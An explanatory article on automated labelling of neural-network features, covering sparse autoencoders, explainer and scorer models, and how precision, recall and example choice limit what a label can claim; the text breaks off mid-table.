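# Automated labelling of learned features in neural networks, and the weakness of evidence from single examples

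## Learned features, activations and labels

Automated labelling uses language models to describe, in ordinary language, what the parts of a neural network respond to. One model receives passages of text that activated a part of the network and writes a short description of what they have in common, such as "words about boats and harbours". A second model uses the description to predict where that part will be active in new text, and the accuracy of its predictions is the description's score. The technique belongs to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

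Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so a finished language model consists of billions of unlabelled numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Labels are one attempt to narrow that gap. How far a label can be trusted depends on what the labelled number is and how many inputs were used to produce the label.

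### From tokens to vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, often several thousand long. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at "bank" ends up different in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes each position on its own. Both parts add their result to the incoming vector *h* and do not overwrite it:

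h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. (For simplicity, the two lines omit a rescaling step, as Barez and colleagues also do.) After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

### Neurons and directions

The calculation inside a standard MLP is

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

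where W₁ and W₂ are grids of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The best-known choice for σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A neuron is one of the intermediate units in this calculation. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight of its own, adds up the products, adds a constant and applies σ. The single number that comes out is the neuron's activation on that token. W₂ then multiplies the activation by a fixed output vector, and the result goes into the residual stream. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 that early labelling work relied on, has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 altogether.

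Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. That convention does not suit the many recent models that use a gated MLP, in which strongly negative activations matter too. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in one such model exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. So "the neuron fires" has no definite meaning without a stated threshold.

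Neurons are a natural place to start looking for features because σ acts on each one separately, which makes them special axes of the activation space. The residual stream has no special axes, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*. An engineer could rotate every vector in it and build the reverse rotation into the weights that come next, and the model would behave identically even though every coordinate had changed. There is therefore little point in asking what a single coordinate of the residual stream, such as the 512th, means.

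Researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector, which they might get by subtracting the model's vector for "man" from its vector for "woman". The activation of a direction on a token is the dot product of the direction and the vector at that token, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For example, a direction in a toy residual stream with three dimensions might be (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the vector at the token "ferry" is (5, 4, −2), the activation is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × (−2) = 6.2. If the vector at "late" is (−1, 1.5, 3), the activation is 0.6.

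Such a reading measures the strength of a concept only if the network stores that concept as a direction. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, has good support for many concepts but known counterexamples for others. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemanticity is the tendency of a single neuron to respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

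Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using a separate direction for each concept, with slight overlap between directions. The overlap causes little interference as long as few of the concepts occur together.

Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in very small networks. One network had to represent five input properties in two dimensions. When the properties occurred often, it represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so one property present at strength 1 produces a false reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, on each neighbour. The readings on the other two are negative, and a ReLU sets them to zero.

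Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a single neuron, which can only be on or off, helps predict the next token in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two unrelated meanings.

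*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons in image models. It mostly blames flaws in the networks' architecture and weak tools. Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, but it persuaded much of the field to stop labelling neurons and look for something cleaner.

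### Sparse autoencoders

The something cleaner was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder takes a vector *h* from the language model and computes one number for every entry on the list. Each entry is called a latent, and its number is called its activation. The decoder multiplies each activation by its latent's fixed direction, which is a column of W_dec, and sums the results to get ĥ, an approximation of *h*. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) calls this column the decoder direction. Training reduces the squared difference between *h* and ĥ, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty drives most activations to exactly zero. Some later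 designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations on each token.

In the toy example, a latent with encoder weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a constant of −1 has an activation of 6.2 − 1 = 5.2 on "ferry". On "late" the sum is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which the ReLU turns into zero. If the latent's decoder direction is also (0.6, 0.8, 0), it contributes 5.2 times that vector, or (3.12, 4.16, 0), towards rebuilding (5, 4, −2). Other latents and the decoder's constant have to supply the remaining (1.88, −0.16, −2). No latent accounts for any part of the model's state that is still missing after that, so no latent's label can describe it.

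Sparsity means that very few latents are non-zero at once: fewer than 60 in the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) labelled for *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. If 50 out of 131,000 latents are active on every token, the average latent fires on about one token in 2,600, or some 3,800 times in 10 million tokens. Firing rates vary widely, though. In an SAE of that size for Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of latents fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and about 15% never fired.

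The training objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction but contains no term for human understanding, so whether a given latent tracks anything a person could name has to be tested. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are fundamentally made of such units or whether the units are a convenient description after the fact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and researchers still disagree about which are easier to label.

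Researchers use the word "feature" for several of these things. Elhage and colleagues weighed three definitions without committing firmly to any, while Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that both track a concept and influence the model's behaviour. A broader definition is more practical for studying labels. Here, a feature is any internal quantity that somebody labels, whether a neuron, a direction or an SAE latent.

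### An activation record

The raw material for a label is a record of a feature's activation on every token of a passage. An invented record for the toy latent might look like this:

| Token | The | ferry | was | late | , | so | Marta | waited | on | the | pier | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0 |

The latent fires on three tokens with a threshold of zero and on two with a threshold of 1. Either way, the sentence is an activating example, a stretch of text on which the feature fires. The labels "words about boats and harbours", "passenger transport" and "things at the seaside" fit the activations about equally well. A sentence about a bus station would help to separate the first label from the second, and one about sandcastles would help to separate the first from the third, but this record contains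 neither. None of the three labels explains why "ferry" has nearly twice the activation of "pier".

Labels vary a good deal in how specific they are. Paulo and colleagues took one sentence from a web corpus and listed the labels of several latents active in it. One label reads "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", which is easy to check against new text. Another begins "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", which excludes very little. A label can fail through low precision, by matching text on which the feature does not fire, or through low recall, by missing text on which it does.

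### Why language models write the labels

For years people labelled features by hand, reading activation records and writing down what they noticed. If a careful reader needs five minutes per feature, the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take 25,600 hours, or about 13 working years. SAEs greatly increased the number of features to label. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of just 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. At five minutes each, 34 million latents would take roughly 1,400 working years. People now mainly spot-check labels. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, for example, human raters covered 81 of them.

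Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the three roles that most later work uses. The subject model is the network whose features need labels. The explainer is a language model that receives activating examples, with the activations marked, and writes the label. The scorer is a language model that receives the label and other text, and predicts how the feature behaves on that text. The scorer does not receive the true activations, so its predictions depend on both the label and its own ability to guess. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer, and GPT-2 XL as the subject model. When the features are SAE latents, the label describes a unit of the SAE rather than a unit of the subject model.

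These labels mostly describe what activates a feature. To learn how the feature affects the output, researchers use attributions and interventions. An attribution is an estimate of how much a feature or input token contributed to one output on one input. In an intervention, researchers set a feature to a chosen value, such as zero, and observe how the output changes.

Early results of automated labelling were poor. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only a little over 1,000 received a label that scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. When OpenAI announced the work, it warned that even a high-scoring label could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it describes a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. A few inputs also support only narrow conclusions. The ferry sentence shows what one latent did on twelve tokens, and an attribution computed on that sentence would apply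 only to that sentence. A latent of average frequency fires on thousands of other tokens in a corpus of modest size.

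## What a label claims about a feature

Three labels fitted the ferry sentence about equally well, yet at most one could be right about the latent in general. A label is a prediction of how the feature will behave on text that nobody has checked. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. A phrase of five or six words leaves much of that hypothesis unstated.

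### The if-and-only-if claim

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, wrote out the strict version. Let Q be a set of test inputs, and let M be the set of all inputs that fall under the label. The label is true of a feature *a* when, for every input *q* in Q,

a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in M

Here a(q) is the feature's activation on *q*, or its highest activation if *q* is several tokens long. The "if" half means the feature fires on every matching input in Q, and the "only if" half means it fires on no other input in Q. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applies the same standard, that an explanation should be both necessary and sufficient for a latent to be active.

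The formula has no definite answer until somebody fixes Q, the threshold and the meaning of the words. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example that shows why Q matters. Suppose a latent fires on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello", and "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the dataset. The label "the word Tom" is then true on that dataset and would get a perfect score, but it is false for English in general.

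Huang and colleagues set the threshold at zero, but a different threshold can change whether a label is judged accurate. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their model's training tokens. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active at all, 25% of those on which it is barely active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. The label "fires only on Arabic script" is therefore wrong for about one in five of the tokens that count as firing at a threshold of zero, and about one in fifty at a threshold of 5. But fewer Arabic tokens count as firing at the higher threshold, so the label "fires on all Arabic script" becomes less accurate.

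Huang and colleagues use the label "years between 2000 and 2003", and chose to read "between" as including 2000 and 2003. If a neuron fires only on 2001 and 2002, the label is exactly right on the exclusive reading, but on the inclusive reading it is wrong about two of the four years. The label also covers the phrase "the year before 2002" and endless other ways of referring to the same years, so any practical test has to replace M with a short list. Their illustrative Q contains the four years plus "pizza" and "$5.75". A neuron that fired on every four-digit year would pass that test, because the list contains no other years, such as 1999 or 2004.

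### Precision and recall

Very few labels are exactly true, so researchers measure how far each half of the claim holds. The precision of a label is the share of matching inputs on which the feature fires. Its recall is the share of inputs on which the feature fires that match the label. Here are some invented counts for the toy latent and the label "words about boats and harbours", over 10,000 tokens:

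| | Latent fires | Latent does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token matches the label | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Token does not match | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The precision is 40/100, or 40%, and the recall is 40/50, or 80%. Huang and colleagues call the 60 failures to fire Type I errors and the 10 unpredicted firings Type II errors.

Precision measures "fires on all such inputs" and recall measures "fires only on such inputs", the reverse of what many readers expect, because the label is being tested. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, describes a label as a classifier that predicts whether the feature is present. Bricken and colleagues start from the feature instead, so their "specificity" corresponds to the label's recall and their "sensitivity" to its precision.

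Precision and recall also depend on how the tester chose the tokens in Q. If the tester kept all 100 matching tokens but only a tenth of the others, about one of the 10 unpredicted firings would remain. Precision would still be 40%, but recall would rise to 40/41, or about 98%, even though the latent and the label had not changed.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the GPT-2 XL labels, found a neuron that became a standard example of an over-broad label. It fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet an explanation that covers every "stop" got a high score. EleutherAI uses a variant that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that, out of 10,000 sentences, 60 contain "don't stop", 40 contain "won't stop" and another 300 contain "stop" in other settings. If the feature fires on exactly the first 100, four possible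 labels compare as follows:

| Label | Sentences that match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any English text | 10,000 | 1% | 100% |
| The word "stop" | 400 | 25% | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 60 | 100% | 60% |

Identifying the correct label requires both precision, which rules out the two broad labels, and recall, which rules out the narrow one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, argue that most real failures are labels that are too broad or too narrow. A label that omits a necessary context is too broad, and one that covers only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron is too narrow.

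The top row is a label that always matches. Its recall is always 100%, and its precision equals the feature's firing rate, which is about 0.04% for a latent that fires on one token in 2,600. A small or unusual test set can make an overly broad label look more precise. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine testing a "pets" neuron on six pictures of animals, three of them cats or dogs. The label "animal" matches all six and still has a precision of 50%. *SAEVerbalizer* guards against the extreme cases by instructing the judge to be wary of labels such as "things" and "important words".

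Labels containing "or" are harder to assess. The strict definition allows them, and the correct label in the table contains one, as would a complete label for any polysemantic neuron. But after each failure, somebody can rescue almost any label by adding "or" and the surprising input. A label that listed every word on which the toy latent fired might fit those 10,000 tokens perfectly but be of little use on the next 10,000. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test a label on data that wasn't used to write it. *SAEVerbalizer* is stricter and accepts a list only if its terms describe one unified property. That rule helps to select tidy features, but it can exclude true labels.

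In practice, over-broad labels seem to be the more common problem. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* reports an informal test in which language models turned some of the paper's labels into regular expressions, which are exact text-matching rules. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of at least 99.5%. The other half had high recall but lower precision, to varying degrees. In a typical case from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" was labelled just "belt".

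### Four claims in one phrase

People who read "Arabic script" beside a feature may take it to mean any of four things:

- The feature fires on all such inputs.
- The feature fires only on such inputs.
- The feature fires more strongly the better the input matches.
- The feature makes the model do something related.

The if-and-only-if claim combines the first two, and often only one of those is true. One feature in the language model Qwen3-4B was labelled as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". *SAGE* (2025) reports that the feature actually detects "can't" and had zero activation on "won't" and "don't". It therefore fires only on negative contractions, but misses most of them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs" actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

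The label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" was too narrow for one GPT-2 XL neuron. Huang and colleagues wrote sentences containing words such as "minor" and "tiny", then replaced each of these words with its opposite. Activations on "major" and "enormous" had much the same distribution as activations on the original words, so the neuron does not fire only on small changes. Another neuron's label, "days of the week", was both too narrow and too broad. The neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it fired on days only when they followed "on".

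A collection of activating examples cannot contain inputs that the feature misses, so missed inputs are hard to notice. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for them without using labels. They gave a language model 15 activating examples of each feature, asked it for 10 similar texts, and checked whether the feature fired on those. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation does not seem to explain this, because human raters found 79% of a sample of the texts that did not activate the feature indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% for real activating examples.

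Precision and recall measure only whether a feature fires, not how strongly. A feature labelled "anger" could satisfy the if-and-only-if claim perfectly and still have an activation of 1 on "furious" and 4 on "slightly annoyed". Anyone who used it to measure anger would rank the two phrases in the wrong order. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structures, describes seven graded latents, which fire strongly on a preferred amino acid in some contexts and weakly on many of its other occurrences. A label that named only the amino acid would leave out that difference.

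A claim about a feature's effects also needs its own evidence. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and its activations would look the same in both cases. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses. To test for use, they would run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but give the neuron the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses this neuron to represent the year, it should answer 2001. Lamsiyah and colleagues also distinguish steering a model with a feature from showing that the model normally relies on it. Researchers may be able to make text more positive with a feature that plays no part in the model's own judgements of sentiment.

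A label that suits one feature may not distinguish it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed a large public set of expert human labels and found that 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. On the strict definition, two features with the same label, Q and threshold must fire on exactly the same inputs. If they do not, the label is false of at least one of them, even if it predicts both well enough to score highly.

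### Is ordinary language too vague?

Huang and colleagues doubt that natural language is a good medium for such claims. One of the GPT-2 XL labels is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether a neuron that fires on question marks would confirm or refute it. More than 30% of the labels in that dataset contain "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food, or only the ingredients of a pizza. When people disagree about a phrase like this, they can ask the speaker what it meant, but current labelling methods provide no way to ask.

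Ratings by language models suggest that the problem is real but worse for some texts than others. Puri and colleagues had several models judge whether a concept was absent from a text, partially expressed or clearly expressed. GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on about 93% of the texts where GPT-4o rated the concept as absent and 79% of those where it rated the concept as clearly expressed, but on only 45% of the partial cases. The judge's instructions also affect the ratings. The prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts a feature as present if the text has the property "or is related to the feature's concept", which in effect adds "related to" to every label.

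Even a loosely worded label can give a definite prediction that can fail, once somebody has listed a set of strings and marked each one as matching or not. Existing annotations can also be used for this. The Boltz-1 researchers took "fires on zinc-coordination residues" to predict that the latent would fire unusually often at sites that biologists had already marked as zinc-binding. They tested 17 latents this way. Every claim about the type of amino acid held up, which they had expected because the explainer had seen the amino acids highlighted. Of the 16 testable claims about context, 11 held up.

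This reply works, but it narrows the claim. A failed test may mean that the label is wrong about the feature, or that the list represented the label poorly. Testers also tend to remove difficult cases. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences, and Puri and colleagues discarded partial matches. Their results therefore apply to clear examples and leave borderline cases largely untested.

Huang and colleagues would prefer a more formal language for labels, and Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) have since built one in *Semantic Regexes*. Its labels combine exact strings, words with all their inflected forms, and fields of meaning such as colours, and they can specify a context or a choice between alternatives. On features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, these labels scored about as well as free English, and their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for one of the standard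 methods. The notation distinguishes a label for the word "stop" alone from one that also covers "stops", "stopped" and "stopping". The fields are still open to interpretation, though, such as whether colours include "rust".

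## How a language model writes a label from activating examples

An explainer writes a label, in English or in a formal notation, from passages of text on which the feature fires. A feature may fire on thousands of passages, but the explainer usually receives no more than about forty, each a sentence or two long, so the choice of passages limits which labels it can produce.

### From image models to GPT-2 XL

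Automated labelling began with image models. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, compared the image regions that activated a neuron with regions that people had already outlined and named. It could only return concepts from that fixed list. MILAN, from 2022, produced free phrases instead. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that it looks for the phrase with the highest pointwise mutual information with the activating regions, which is

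log [ p(phrase | regions) / p(phrase) ]

Dividing by the phrase's general probability penalises phrases that would suit almost any image. For example, suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.10 given the regions and 0.05 in general, while "dog ears" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0005. The ratios are 2 and 40, so MILAN would select "dog ears" even though "animal" is more probable given the regions.

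Researchers usually judged a neuron's description by the images that activated the neuron most, but *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that these images cover only a very small part of the neuron's activations.

In May 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts (3.84 million tokens in total) through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For each neuron, OpenAI picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a long list, with one token and its activation per line, and wrote a short description.

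Activations vary in scale from neuron to neuron, so OpenAI converted them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which follows the same approach, maps negative activations to 0 and the neuron's maximum to 10. If the toy latent from the ferry sentence had a maximum of 6.5, its activation of 5.2 on "ferry" would become 8, and 2.8 on "pier" would become 4. The 0.3 on "the" would become 0, so the explainer's input would not show that the latent had fired there.

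OpenAI also tried revising the labels. GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples to its own label, OpenAI measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the label using the results. The revised labels scored higher.

The stored activations also contained small errors. In August 2023, OpenAI reported in its code notes (archived by Ecosyste.ms) that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of the function σ from the original. For GPT-2 Small, the median error in an activation was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was wrong by more than 0.17. Errors this small would rarely change a label, but they could change whether a neuron counts as firing at a threshold of zero.

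### The EleutherAI pipeline

Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline for SAE latents, which EleutherAI distributes as a software library called Delphi. It writes a label in seven steps:

1. Run a corpus through the subject model. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens.
2. Store the activations of every latent. Most are zero on any given token, so the record can leave those out.
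3. Choose 40 activating examples for each latent, from across its range of activations and not just the top.
4. Cut each example down to a window of 32 tokens. The firing tokens can be anywhere in the window.
5. Put double angle brackets around each firing token, or around a whole run of them, and list their strengths after the example.
6. Give the examples and a set of instructions to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.
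7. Keep the last line of the reply as the label.

The prompt contains instructions to describe briefly what the examples have in common, and demonstrations with sample answers. In one demonstration, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The listed strengths for "over", "the" and "moon" are 5, 6 and 9, which shows the explainer that the feature's activation increases over the phrase.

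Two of the instructions make labels neater but less informative. One lets the explainer leave out uninformative examples, so a reader cannot tell whether a label fits 40 examples or only 25. The other is "Do not make lists of possible interpretations," so an explainer that finds two plausible labels has to drop one without recording it.

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling at $200 per million features. At that price, labelling the 34 million features in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $6,800. The cost depends heavily on the explainer. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that an earlier version of the pipeline would cost $160 per million features with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

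### Two labels for the same five examples

Suppose the explainer receives these five invented snippets. Bold type marks the firing tokens.

| Snippet | Strength |
|---|---|
| The lease expires on 14 **March** 2019 unless | 9 |
| She was born on 2 **June** 1961 in Leeds | 9 |
| The offer is open until 30 **April**, when | 8 |
| a letter postmarked 7 **October** and addressed to | 8 |
| We will be closed on 24 **December** for | 7 |

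"Dates" would be a reasonable label for the unmarked text, but the marks make it less likely because the latent does not fire on the day numbers or the years. The years also cannot explain the activations on "March" and "June", because in this kind of language model the activation on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

Two labels still fit every snippet: "names of months" and "names of months after a day number". A sixth snippet separates them:

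It rained for most of April that year

The second label is too narrow if the latent fires on "April" here, and the first is too broad if it does not. For example, if only the months that follow a day number activate the latent, and these are 60% of the months in the corpus, "names of months" would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 60%.

In that case, the explainer would never receive the sixth snippet, because the pipeline collects only text on which the latent fires. The explainer would have to rely on the absence of such snippets from its examples. If the latent fired on all months, five firing examples chosen at random would all contain a day number only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and 40 examples would almost never do so. A random sample in which every example contains a day number could therefore justify the narrower label. This reasoning fails for the five strongest examples,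 though, since a latent might fire on every month but most strongly on months in full dates.

OpenAI's revision step deals with the problem more directly by asking GPT-4 for counterexamples to a label. For the label "names of months", GPT-4 might well suggest a sentence about April rain.

### Which settings matter

Paulo and colleagues varied the settings on a test set of more than 500 latents. For each latent, a scorer used only the label to sort passages into those that activate the latent and those that do not. The scores below are the share of passages sorted correctly. Random labels scored 0.51.

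| Setting | Median score |
|---|---|
| Number of examples | 0.71 with 10, 0.72 with 20, 0.74 with 40, 0.73 with 60 |
| Explainer | 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.74 with Llama 3.1 70B, 0.75 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Chain of thought (written reasoning before the label) | 0.74 without, 0.73 with |
| Activation strengths in the prompt | 0.73 without, 0.74 with |
| Corpus | 0.74 with RedPajama-v2, 0.76 with the Pile |

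The size of the explainer mattered most, but only up to a point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored barely higher than Llama 3.1 70B, and a person who labelled 100 latents also scored 0.74. More examples helped up to about 40. Changing the corpus made almost as much difference as going from 10 examples to 40, although Paulo and colleagues conclude that the corpus does not matter much. These effects are all small compared with the differences between latents. At the standard settings, the middle half of the latents scored between 0.63 and 0.85.

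Average scores can also stay similar while individual scores change a lot. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tried four corpora on an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model. The mean score on a similar test varied only from 0.655 to 0.688, but stable differences between features accounted for 15% of the variation in scores. A feature with a good label on one corpus often had a poor one on another. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a feature that responds to program code should look different on Wikipedia. But the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, both general collections of web text.

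Chain of thought has done no better in other tests. EleutherAI found in 2024 that it led explainers to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels, and the research lab Transluce found that it lowered scores. These tests used models from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer explainers such as GPT-5.5.

The format of the examples seems to matter more for weaker explainers. Lee and colleagues compared OpenAI's list of tokens and activations with a new format, ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens. The new format cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. Five of the paper's authors rated the labels without knowing which prompt had produced them. Labels written by GPT-3.5 averaged 3.5 out of 5 with the old format and 4.3 with the new one, while those written by GPT-4 averaged about 4.4 with both.

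Explainers can do well in tests where the right answer is known. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment in which Singh, Hsu and colleagues replaced neurons with artificial functions that each responded to a known property of text, such as sarcasm. Their method used a language model to summarise the short phrases that activated a function most, and it identified 88% of the properties. When they restricted the text it could search, or added a lot of noise, the figure fell to about 67%. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that even these results may be too favourable, because the searched text came from the same dataset as the properties.

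Some recent prompts also tell the explainer about the feature's effects. The *np_max-act-logits* prompt from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, shows the explainer 24 tokens around each peak activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also gave GPT-5.5 both activating text and effects on the output in *SAE Interprets MoE*. A label from such a prompt may describe what activates the feature, what the feature does, or a mixture, so readers need to know which prompt produced it.

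### Writing many labels and keeping the best

Paulo and colleagues write one label for each feature. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) instead uses the Delphi library to write several labels for each feature and keeps the one that scores best. It rejects even that label if it falls below a quality threshold.

At Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this on a much larger scale in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelling all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model has gated MLPs, so they labelled each neuron's strongest positive and strongest negative activations separately. One neuron had its most positive activations on text about the east, such as "east coast", and its most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest.

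The explainer received 10 to 20 of a neuron's top examples, with the most active tokens marked. Choi and colleagues varied the examples and the demonstration between attempts to get more diverse labels. This helped with one neuron whose top examples included a passage of legal English in capitals, some Russian and some Italian. One attempt produced the label "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01 out of 1. In another, the explainer identified that the neuron responded to the letters "ab" inside words such as "stab" and "CAB", and this label scored 0.86.

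Writing dozens of labels for every neuron is expensive, so Choi and colleagues trained explainers to write good labels in fewer attempts:

1. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 labels for each side of 2,000 neurons, and a scorer picked the best.
2. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the winning labels.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 labels for each side of every neuron, and the best went into a public database.
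4. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on database labels for 8,000 neurons.

The final 8B explainer scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini that had supplied its training data. Transluce has published the explainer's weights on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, but the database contains GPT-4o mini's labels because Transluce could produce those more quickly. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, an 8B Llama model without such training did clearly worse than a 70B one. These results suggest that training on good labels can offset much of the disadvantage of using a smaller model, although the two groups used different features and scores.

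Labelling the whole model cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. That is 230 times what Paulo and colleagues estimate per feature, but it covers 50 labels for each neuron and the scoring needed to choose between them.

Choosing the best of 25 labels favours those that happen to suit the passages used for scoring. Choi and colleagues checked for this by scoring the winning labels for 100 neurons on new passages. The new scores were often slightly lower but differed by only 0.04 on average, so chance contributed little to the original scores.

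A more serious problem is that the scorer was also fine-tuned on automated labels, which could train it to give high scores to wording that people find unhelpful. This scorer gave the automated labels an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels by a human expert who spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron. An ordinary Llama 3.1 70B model scored both lower, but still rated the automated labels higher, at 0.38 to 0.34. The advantage is therefore probably real but modest. It applies mainly to top examples, because the explainer and the scorer worked mostly with those.

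### What the pipeline cannot see

Even pipelines that use more examples show the explainer very little text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The last column below is the number of examples times the window length.

| Pipeline | Tokens searched | Examples | Window | Tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
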